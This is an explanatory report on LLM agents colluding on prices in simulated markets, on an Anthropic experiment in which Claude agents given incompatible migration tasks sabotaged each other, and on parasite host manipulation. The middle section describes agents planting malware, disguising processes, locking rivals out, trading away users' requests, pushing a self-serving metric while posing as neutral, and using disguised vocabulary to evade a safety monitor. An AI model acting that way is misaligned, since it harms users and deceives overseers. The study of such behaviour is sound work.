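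Prices probably fell with four and five sellers because larger groups find it harder to settle on a common price without messages. Impatience can't easily explain the drop, because the discount factor (δ) of 0.95 is above the 0.80 that five sellers of identical goods would need to sustain collusion.

### Cartels in an auction

Messages make that step easier. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. All six were language models with the goal of maximising their total profit. They had a chat channel, which the prompts compared to WhatsApp. The prompts explained how to send messages but not what to use them for, and told the agents they could stay silent.

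All 13 models tested, from seven developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, used the chat to form cartels. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning. In one game, a seller running on Claude Opus 4 had a cost of 6 and urged the others to hold out for 70 or more. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the logs for illegality on a scale of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

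These percentages are rough because they depend on one AI judge, which was also one of the models tested. The judge looked for evidence of anti-competitive conduct, so its scores don't measure how much prices rose. The prompts also described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled by a separate system, which may have made the agents less likely to question whether a plan was legal. No version of the experiment explicitly banned price-fixing, and the models date from 2025.

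The trading rule made deals between sellers and buyers unrealistically easy, because each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. Some sellers made these deals when they could not message each other. For example, a seller would ask for 40 and have the buyer bid 64, so that they were sure to be matched and would trade at 52. If buyers had to pay what they bid, this buyer would have paid 64 instead.

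### A platform and its sellers

Firms can also harm customers together without agreeing on anything or even watching each other. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated an online shop with a platform, six sellers and a shopping agent that buys for consumers. The platform decided how to rank products and which ones got a badge. The sellers decided how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to pay for a better position. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds.

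The shopping agent was a formula, not a live language model. It scored each product on quality and price, then added a bonus for things that shouldn't matter, such as being at the top of the list. Affonso based the size of these bonuses on measurements of real models, which strongly favour products near the top.

| Who learned | Consumers' gain (quality minus price) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with products ranked by quality | 0.303 | |
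| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both the platform and the sellers learned, consumers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the two effects had added up, because the platform's choices changed the effect of the sellers' efforts. As long as the platform ranked products by quality, better sellers had higher profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so these efforts steered the shopping agent toward good products. When the platform ranked purely by payment, poor sellers could buy the top position and use the same tricks there.

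Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", but it is collusion only in a loose sense. A platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same weakness, but they aren't competitors, and neither has to resist a temptation to undercut the other. Because they exploit the same weakness, the harm is also easier to prevent than a cartel's, at least in the simulation, where the agent's bias toward certain positions accounted for most of the loss. When Affonso removed this bias and left only the sellers' manipulation, consumers did better than in the fair market. A real shopping agent might get some of the same protection by shuffling the list before reading it.

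### Why copies of one model act alike

Sellers who can't talk have to arrive at the same price independently. This is easier for copies of one model, because copies with similar instructions and information tend to make the same choice even when there are thousands of options. Anthropic gives several examples:

- Eighteen of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
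- In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- More than half of the agents in a group that had to build something impressive chose one of the same two kinds of program.

The same tendency can also ruin cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. With typical payoffs, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. When the game is repeated, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, much as in the pricing game.

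Anthropic's agents played a repeated version and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't say why they defected when they did, but agents that are alike act alike, whether or not that is good for them. If one copy concludes that this is the round to take the 5 points, the others are likely to conclude the same, and everyone gets 1.

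In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They overloaded the system with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

An obvious remedy is for competing firms to use different models, but this doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers and no communication, using the cheapest models from four developers. The index in the table is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly:

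| Sellers in the market | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

GPT's score was negative because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because it competed. Across all the markets, mixed groups colluded slightly less than groups of copies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one of each had a much lower index than the average for groups of copies, so some mixtures help. Keppo and colleagues found a larger effect from mixing kinds of algorithm. When a language model faced a simple program that had learned its prices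 by trial and error, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

### Strategy or habit

High prices don't prove that agents are colluding strategically. A model's training text may have biased it against price wars, or the prompt may have made it cautious. It would then charge a high price whatever its rivals did.

Lee's results give this objection some support. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50 (220 cases each), although the monopoly price was 2.05. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00 for the rest of the game and earned less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Agents also rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. In the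 derivation above, retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, so these agents weren't following that strategy closely.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. The one that repeated this aim led to clearly higher prices than the one that pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* reports a very small test by two software engineers, Jain and Kiran (2025), in which two Gemini agents decided how much of two products to make. When the prompt mentioned efficiency, the agents divided the market completely after two rounds. When it instructed them to dominate their competitor, they took five rounds to divide it even partly.

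There is also evidence that agents respond to their rivals. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. The model matched the program's price from round 3, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and both reached the maximum price by round 21. This was a single run. In repeated tests with slightly different goods, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index of how far prices rose above the competitive level. This suggests that the high prices depended partly on seeing the rival's price and did not come purely from habit.

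To test the role of price wars directly, Fish and colleagues rewound their games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The notes therefore affect the price, but a model that simply follows its prompt would do the same. They also found weak signs of reward and punishment. When a rival's price was $1 lower, an agent's next price was about 10 cents lower on average under one prompt and 2 cents lower under the other.

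The role of training text is the hardest part to test, because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular documents. But agents can collude without any training text. *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes trading programs that learned only from profits and losses. Some avoided aggressive trades until a large market swing triggered them, which resembles a threat of punishment. Others had become too cautious after early losses. Both kinds earned cartel-like profits without communicating.

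Both explanations are probably partly right, with habit setting the opening price and reactions to rivals shaping some later prices. The balance between them affects how long high prices would last. Agents that seldom retaliate let a rival profit by undercutting them. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a learning algorithm that priced just below a language model took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds, and the model gave up its high price after about 200. But undercutting doesn't always bring prices down. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more, yet both models' prices stayed far above the competitive price of 1.33 throughout the game.

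### The missing agreement

Customers pay the same high price whether it comes from strategy or habit, but the difference may matter to a court because, as Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors. Regulators have therefore tended to look for communication, assuming that people can't keep up a cartel without it.

Agents that fix prices over a chat leave messages as evidence. An investigator can read them, but if no person at either firm wrote or read them, it may still be unclear whether the firms agreed to anything. Agents that match prices on a public board leave only the prices, and firms may lawfully look at each other's public prices. Affonso's platform and sellers are even further from an agreement, since they never communicate or respond to each other's behaviour.

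Jain and Kiran describe American cases in which authorities had something more concrete to cite. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department argued in a hotel price-fixing case that companies can't use algorithms to evade antitrust law. The Justice Department also alleged that the software company RealPage let landlords share sensitive rent data and align their rents. Both cases involved pricing software from an outside company. When rival firms' agents collude through prices alone, the firms may share no software or private data.

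Firms may not know that their agents are colluding. Fish and colleagues imagine an honest shopkeeper who asks a model whether it would collude with other sellers. When they asked ChatGPT this in 2024, it said it would not, even though agents built on GPT-4 had charged collusive prices in their experiments. Officials don't seem inclined to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

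A firm could tell its agent not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, their prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Firms have little reason to add an instruction that lowers their profits, and an authority may find it hard to verify that they have added one.

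A court that found agents had colluded would still have to decide who is responsible. In Lee's markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept the price high while DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more. A rule against leading prices upward would therefore penalize Gemini, even though it earned less, while a rule that punished whoever gained most would penalize DeepSeek, even though its price was lower.

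## Sabotage between agents with incompatible tasks

In one experiment from Anthropic's August study, three agents had tasks that could not all succeed. They sabotaged each other, although nobody had told them to attack or even to compete. This is the most direct evidence that agents can become hostile without being prompted to. The agents that fixed prices in the same study, by contrast, had a common interest in keeping prices high.

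### Three agents and one server

Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the job of moving the same Python backend, the part of a web service that users never see, to another programming language. One copy had to use Go, another Rust and the third TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. The backend ran on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and each copy ran on a separate virtual machine. No copy knew at first that the others existed. The agents worked for four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

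The backend could not move to three languages at once, so an agent that deployed its own version undid another agent's work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, even though the cause could have been a colleague with different orders or an automatic process restoring an older version.

The agents then began to disable each other's work. They shut off rivals' user accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' processes, and planted malicious code that looked as if another agent had written it. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive and calls the code self-replicating malware. Such malware is ordinary software, so unlike the self-replicating messages described earlier, it can work without another agent reading and obeying it.

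The agents also hid what they were doing. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to disguise a program that kept shutting down rivals' processes as a routine health monitor. The disguises were meant to fool other agents, but they could equally mislead a human administrator checking the list of running programs.

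Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. The last column is an inference from the definitions:

| Ending | What the agents did | Likely result for their users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights | One user gets the chosen language |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer | One user gets the chosen language |
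| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way | Depends on the agreement |
| Not settled | The agents reached none of these outcomes in four hours | Nobody can rely on the backend |

Passivity looks like the responsible choice for each agent that withdraws, but it rewards whichever agent is least willing to stop.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the comparison, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Anthropic attributes this to those models' repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. By contrast, most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

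In many of the peaceful endings, an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, and asked a human to step in. Some apologised. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly" itself. The clean-up is better evidence of a real change than the apologies, because an agent can apologise without changing what it does.

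The 98% figure describes only how the Mythos 5 runs ended. Mythos agents often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. In its reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other two agents' access and noted that this was "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but also thought the alternative might be an endless struggle that left the service unusable. This concern is reasonable, but an agent that acts on it uses force before finding out what the others want, and the agents it locks out then depend on it to change its mind. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force sooner.

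### A contest that favoured its designer

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They agreed to measure the application's performance in each language and let the winner keep the backend. This did less damage than sabotage, and it looks fair.

The Rust agent's private reasoning makes its proposal look less fair. The agent wanted a criterion the others would accept as objective, and it expected Rust to win on performance. It described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents conceded.

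Even if every measurement in the contest is accurate, the outcome can depend on who picked the measures. In an invented example, Rust scores 9 out of 10 for speed, Go 8 and TypeScript 5. For how easily the company's own programmers could maintain the result, Rust scores 3, Go 6 and TypeScript 10. Rust wins on speed alone, but if both measures count equally, TypeScript wins with an average of 7.5, compared with 7 for Go and 6 for Rust.

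Anthropic doesn't report any lies by the Rust agent, and arguing for a favourable measure is normal in human negotiations. But the agent tried to look neutral while choosing a measure for its own benefit, which comes close to deceiving others by encouraging a false belief. Its opponents could have protected themselves by asking what their users cared about or by proposing a second measure.

The losing agents also gave up their users' requests for Go and TypeScript, which nobody had authorised them to trade for a place in a tournament. Anthropic defines a truce as any settlement that all the agents accept, so a high truce rate can include runs in which agents abandoned what their users wanted. Such a truce has quite different implications for human control from one in which the agents stop and ask a person to decide.

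### When fighting pays

An agent that backs down protects the shared server but may lose its task to an agent that doesn't. The hawk-dove game, which biologists use to study contests between animals, shows when this makes fighting worthwhile. Two players meet over a prize worth *V*. A "hawk" fights for it, while a "dove" shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and the loser pays a cost *C*. The average payoffs are:

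- a hawk that meets a dove gets V, and the dove gets 0;
- two doves get V/2 each;
- two hawks get (V − C)/2 each.

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. A player who meets opponents at random can then expect:

- as a hawk, p × (V − C)/2 + (1 − p) × V;
- as a dove, (1 − p) × V/2.

Setting these equal and simplifying gives p = V/C. If the share of hawks is below V/C, they do better than doves and their share grows. If it is above V/C, hawks meet each other too often and their share shrinks. The population therefore settles at V/C, as long as V is below C. If the prize is worth more than the harm from losing a fight, hawks always do better and everyone ends up fighting.

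With a prize worth 10, the results are:

| Cost of losing a fight | Share that fights | Meetings in which both fight | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 6% | 3.75 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 12.5 | 80% | 64% | 1 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |

If nobody fought, each player would get 5. When fights become less harmful, they also become more common. As long as the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the prize, the increase in fighting outweighs the reduction in harm, so players end up worse off. Once everyone is fighting, reducing the harm further does help them, because fights can't become any more common.

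Anthropic didn't measure *V* or *C*, but using force was probably easy and low-risk for the agents in its set-up. An agent with administrator rights can lock out a rival with a few commands and no risk of injury, and the people who depend on the server bear most of the damage.

A lockout can also give an advantage to whoever strikes first, which the simple game leaves out. Suppose an agent knows that its opponent will fight, and has a probability *w* of winning. Fighting gives it an average of wV − (1 − w)C, and backing down gives it nothing. Fighting therefore pays if:

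w > C / (V + C)

If the agent gains 10 if it wins and loses 40 if it fails, it needs better than an 80% chance of winning to justify a fight. Fighting would be reckless if the two sides were evenly matched, but an agent that can remove a rival's access before the rival responds could realistically have odds that good.

The game can't explain the differences between models, since all of them faced the same situation and some made peace far more often. They may value the outcomes differently. An agent that wants to avoid harming colleagues in effect faces a higher *C*, even if the lockout is technically easy. The agents could also leave each other messages, which let them avoid the game altogether by agreeing to share or by handing the decision to a person.

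### Flooding a shared queue

Agents can block each other without attacking anyone or assuming that others are hostile. The agents that overloaded Anthropic's shared job system used background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In the run with 2.4 million requests, the system accepted about one job for every 20,500 requests. A single program sending 30 requests per second would need about 22 hours to send all 2.4 million.

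Each agent had a reason to send more requests. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate, and the system picks among the requests at random. Each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent doubles its rate, it sends 2 of every 11 requests and gets about 18% of the places. If all ten double their rates, each gets a tenth again, but the system has twice as many requests to process. Past some point, handling requests uses capacity that the jobs need.

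The agents needed a rule that covered all ten, such as a limit on how often each could ask, because if only two had agreed to a truce, the other eight could have taken the places they gave up. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the underlying model's tendency to cooperate.

### How much the artificial conditions matter

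Critics could say that Anthropic engineered the conflict by giving three agents impossible orders and the means to sabotage each other. Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict under those conditions is "not a bug" but a foreseeable outcome. Sehgal meant this as a warning to companies that deploy agents, but it also implies that the set-up contributed to the result as much as the models did.

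Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the test. It doesn't identify the case, but a likely candidate appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published two months earlier. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of them killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They disguised the names of their processes, launched decoys and wrote scripts that killed duplicates.

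Some of these agents also misunderstood why their processes were dying. They thought a safety filter was reacting to keywords in their reasoning, so they decided to use a "disguised vocabulary". A conflict between agents thus led them to try to hide their reasoning from a monitor that had nothing to do with the problem.

This case answers part of the objection. Sharing a workspace was enough to cause a conflict, though nobody had designed the setup to produce one and no agent had to fail at its mathematics problems for another to succeed. But this was the only incident of its kind that Anthropic's monitoring found in its internal traffic, which includes test runs as well as ordinary work. Such conflicts were therefore very rare at the time, though they could become more common as companies put more agents on the same systems.

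The agents may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considers this possibility somewhat more often than many recent Claude models. When Anthropic altered Mythos 5's internal activity to reduce this suspicion, the model's behaviour in other safety tests didn't change dramatically, which makes it less likely that test awareness explains the sabotage. The suspicion can also cause harm, because an agent may treat real computers as part of an exercise. Anthropic has disclosed four cybersecurity incidents that it found by searching transcripts of tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it had to notify the outside parties affected. Those incidents didn't involve agents fighting each other.

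Administrator rights are a more practical concern, because the worst sabotage depended on them. An agent that can change only its own files can't lock anyone out. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that companies should give agents only the permissions their task requires. In terms of the hawk-dove game, this makes force harder or impossible. Some sabotage would remain possible, because each agent's job included replacing the backend, and an agent with just that permission could still keep overwriting the others' work.

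The lack of a warning probably matters most for how hostile the agents appear. Human engineers who kept finding their work undone, on a server they thought was theirs alone, might also suspect an intruder, so some of the early sabotage may have been mistaken self-defence. That mistake is less of an excuse for the later disguises and lockouts. A well-behaved agent would have asked its user before disabling a stranger's account. The mathematics agents had no useful warning either, and the owners of real agents often won't know whose agents theirs will meet.

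Using identical copies could have made either conflict or truces more likely. Copies tend to react alike, so if one assumes an attack and retaliates, the other two probably will as well. But similarity may also make peace easier, because if one agent proposes a truce, the other two are likely to find it reasonable. Part of the 98% truce rate could therefore come from Mythos 5 dealing only with copies of itself.

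### Warned agents from different developers

An experiment that told some agents about the others in advance would help distinguish sabotage in mistaken self-defence from sabotage to complete the task. If sabotage nearly disappeared among the warned agents, most of the hostility probably came from a misunderstanding that a simple notice could prevent. If they still locked each other out, the incompatible tasks would be the better explanation.

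Mixing agents from different developers would test whether the truces depend on similarity. There is some reason to expect their behaviour to differ widely. DigiconAsia describes a simulation by Emergence AI of five virtual towns, each with ten agents, that ran for up to 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast each governed one town, and a mixture of models governed the fifth. The outcomes differed sharply. Governing a town is very different from sharing a server, so the results don't show which models would fight, but they are a reason not to treat Claude's behaviour as typical of all agents.

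The two changes would have to be separate, because a single test of warned, mixed agents could not show which change made the difference. That gives four groups:

| | Agents without a warning | Agents with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Anthropic's experiment | Shows the effect of knowing about the others |
| Models from different developers | Shows the effect of mixing models | Shows whether a warning also works between unlike agents |

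With 120 runs in each group, a measured rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the comparison could detect large effects but not small ones. Researchers would also need to record how many runs included any sabotage, because a run that ends in a truce may have included a lockout earlier.

A further group should have tasks that can all succeed, such as three separate programs on the same server. Anthropic's experiment had no such comparison, so it can't separate sabotage caused by incompatible goals from sabotage caused by sharing a machine. Repeating the tests without administrator rights would also check the hawk-dove prediction directly. If the difficulty of using force affects these agents' behavior, fewer of them should fight when a lockout is harder.

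## How parasites manipulate hosts and how hosts fight back

Parasites were making other animals act against their own interests long before humans existed. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wyatt (2019) showed a 48-million-year-old fossil leaf with bite scars like those that ants leave today when a fungus is about to kill them. Biologists call it host manipulation when a parasite alters its host's behaviour in a way that helps the parasite spread. The term doesn't imply intention. If some variants of a fungus happen to make ants die in places where the fungus grows well, those variants leave more descendants and become more common.

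### Genes that act in another body

Richard Dawkins gave the standard account of how parasites manipulate hosts in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, such as the colour of its fur. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body that carries it. A beaver's genes affect its dam as well as its teeth, and a parasite's genes can affect what its host does. Natural selection favours genes whose effects help them spread, wherever those effects occur.

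*Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) describes an unusually clear case of a parasite's gene changing its host's behaviour. Moth caterpillars infected with a certain virus climb to a high place, die and burst, which scatters virus particles over the ground below. The virus carries a gene for an enzyme that inactivates a hormone that normally regulates the caterpillar's daily cycle of climbing and descending.

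For most parasites nobody has found such a gene, and sick animals often behave strangely anyway. As *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* points out, a change after infection may help the parasite, help the host, help both, or be a by-product that helps neither. Robert Poulin proposed four tests for telling these apart, in *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals* (1995):

- Complexity: the change involves more than doing a bit more or less of something.
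- Fit: it looks designed for its supposed function.
- Repeated origin: similar changes have evolved independently in several lineages of parasites or hosts.
- Fitness: it increases the survival or reproduction of the parasite (or of the host, if the change is a defence).

Few of the examples known in 1995 passed more than two tests. Most were simple increases or decreases in an activity, and for most, nobody had shown that either the parasite or the host benefited.

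A parasite may benefit from its host's behavior without having any special means of controlling it. *Zombies without puppeteers* (2026) gives the example of a wasp that deserts its nest because it is injured or ill. If the wasp happens to end up where its parasites can mate, they benefit from an ordinary reaction to sickness.

### The fungus and the ant

The carpenter ant *Camponotus leonardi* nests in the rainforest canopy of Thailand. When the fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* infects a worker, the ant ends up alone in the undergrowth, bites into the underside of a leaf and dies there. A stalk then grows out of the back of its head and releases spores.

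Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009) measured where this happens in *The Life of a Dead Ant*. The 51 dead *C. leonardi* in their plots hung an average of 25 cm above the soil. All the ants they recorded were on the underside of a leaf, and 98% had bitten a vein. To find out whether the place matters to the fungus, they moved some newly dead ants elsewhere. Loreto, Elliot and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies*, did something similar with a related fungus in Brazil, but put the dead ants inside nests:

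| New location | Infected dead ants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forest floor | 16 | 14 disappeared within a day. The fungus grew abnormally in the other two, which disappeared later. |
| Canopy, 15 m up | 7 | The fungus grew abnormally and never produced a stalk. |
| Nest with live ants | 14 | 9 disappeared. The other 5 produced no normal stalk. |
| Nest material without ants | 14 | 8 showed no growth, and 6 grew short, twisted stalks that could not have released spores. |

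None of the relocated fungi reached the stage at which they could spread, so the fungus can't spread from an ant that dies at home. This is strong evidence that where the ant dies affects the fungus's fitness, but scavengers probably explain most of the result on the forest floor, where uninfected dead ants also vanished within a day. The experiments also didn't test heights of one or two metres, so they show that leaving the nest and the canopy matters, but not that 25 cm is the best height.

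The infected ant's behavior in its last hours meets the complexity criterion. Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, watched 12 infected ants for about 20 hours in total. The ants wandered without direction and had convulsions that often threw them off the vegetation, which kept them from returning to the canopy. For comparison, the researchers took 13 ants from a trail and put them on the ground. All but one, which a spider caught, were climbing back up a tree within an hour. In all 16 cases with a recorded time, the infected ants bit their leaves at around noon. Their jaw muscles had wasted away, so their jaws stayed locked after death.

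Hughes and colleagues found fungal cells filling the ants' heads and surrounding the brain, but none inside it. Wyatt cites later three-dimensional images in which the fungus made up half of the ant's weight and grew around and through its muscle fibres, with almost none in the brain. The fungus may therefore act on the muscles directly, although it could also release chemicals that reach the brain.

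The evidence that host manipulation evolved more than once is more indirect. Related fungi make other ants bite bark or twigs, but these fungi may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor. The caterpillar virus is a better comparison because it is unrelated to the fungus and also makes its host die in a place that helps the virus spread.

### Toxoplasma and the fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, can infect many warm-blooded animals but reproduces sexually only in cats. It forms cysts in the brains of rats and mice, and infected rodents lose some of their fear of cat odour. If a cat eats one of these rodents, the parasite can reproduce sexually.

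The case for manipulation rests largely on whether infected rats lose only their fear of cats, which would seem to help the parasite reach a cat, or lose fear in general, which could simply be brain damage. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) state in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* that infected rats respond normally to the odours of other predators and in tests of anxiety and smell. They also found that infection changed activity in the brain areas that produce the defensive reaction to cat odour.

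In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) came to the opposite conclusion about mice. Infected mice were attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only odour present. But when they could choose between bobcat, fox, guinea pig and their own odour, they spent extra time near the fox and guinea pig odours and showed no particular interest in the bobcat odour. They were also less afraid of an anaesthetised rat and of the experimenter's hand. A study that used only cat urine might have reported a specific attraction to cats.

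The mice with the most cysts changed the most, and Boillat and colleagues attribute the changes to inflammation of the brain. This explanation fits poorly with an earlier result. In *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) found that mice stayed unafraid of cat urine even after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites. Lasting damage from early inflammation might explain this, but one would then expect Boillat and colleagues' mild strains to have had a larger effect.

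Rats and mice may also differ. In a more recent rat study, *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats*, infected animals spent about 40% longer near cat urine than near dog urine. This suggests that the effect is specific to cats, but the evidence is weak because each group had only six rats.

The parasite could benefit even if infected mice lose their fear of everything, not just cats, because a fearless mouse is presumably easier for a cat to catch. Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, calls increased predation by cats only plausible. The most direct field evidence comes from *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals*, which compared water voles killed by cats with voles caught in traps. The parasite was present in 11.1% of the voles killed by cats and in none of the trapped voles. But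 the trapped voles came from other places and times, so infection may have been rarer where and when they were caught. *Toxoplasma* is therefore a less convincing example than the ant fungus on every one of Poulin's tests, although it is more famous.

### Arms races and unequal stakes

If manipulation harms hosts, selection should favour hosts that resist it, and then parasites that overcome the resistance. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs analysed these cycles of adaptation and counter-adaptation in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) and asked why one side might stay ahead.

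One of their answers is the life-dinner principle. They suggested that a rabbit runs faster than a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox can still breed after losing a race but a rabbit can't, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit's speed.

Cuckoos have more to lose than the birds they parasitise. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes the host's eggs and young out. The hosts lose that brood but can often breed again, whereas the young cuckoo dies if they recognise the egg and throw it out. Cuckoos are therefore under strong selection to lay eggs that look like the host's.

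Parasites often have other advantages. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* lists larger populations, shorter generations and higher mutation rates, all of which speed up evolution. These advantages matter a great deal for bacteria but not for cuckoos, which are no more numerous than their hosts and breed no faster.

Cuckoos benefit from what Dawkins and Krebs called the rare-enemy effect. Every living cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled a host, but many of the host's ancestors never met a cuckoo. A defence that has drawbacks can't spread if hosts seldom need it.

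Suppose that checking for foreign eggs costs a bird 1% of its young on average, because it sometimes throws out one of its own. Suppose also that a cuckoo destroys the whole brood, and that checking saves the brood half of the time. If *q* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, checking pays when:

0.5 × q > 0.01, or q > 2%

If cuckoos visit 1% of nests, careless birds leave more young than careful ones. At 5%, careful birds do better.

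In the 1980s, the zoologists Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke tested birds' defences against cuckoos by putting model eggs in their nests. Many of the cuckoo's regular hosts often rejected eggs unlike their own, while species that make unsuitable hosts, for example because they feed their young on seeds, rarely did. Meadow pipits and white wagtails in Iceland, where cuckoos don't breed, were also less likely to reject such eggs than their relatives in Britain. This is good evidence that cuckoos caused the defence to evolve.

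Dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own, even though cuckoos regularly use their nests. Cuckoos may have begun to exploit dunnocks too recently for a defence to evolve, or they may visit too few nests for the benefit of rejecting odd eggs to outweigh the risk of dunnocks rejecting their own by mistake. Dunnocks should eventually start to reject cuckoo eggs if the first explanation is right, but keep accepting them if the second is.

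### The Red Queen

An arms race need not leave either side better off. Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) to explain why, in the fossil record, older lineages seemed as likely to go extinct as younger ones within a group of similar organisms. If species became steadily better adapted to a fixed environment, older lineages should have been safer.

Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also evolving. An improvement in one makes life harder for its competitors, prey or hosts until they adapt. The Red Queen hypothesis is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. Palaeontologists have since disputed how constant extinction rates are, and biologists now apply the idea mostly to parasites and hosts.

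In that setting, the two sides may cycle instead of escalating. For example, hosts might come in two types, A and B, with each parasite able to infect only one of them. If 90% of hosts are type A, parasites that infect type A do best and become common. Type B hosts then suffer less disease and increase, until parasites that infect type B have the advantage. Both populations keep changing, but today's hosts are no more resistant to today's parasites than their ancestors were to the parasites of their time.

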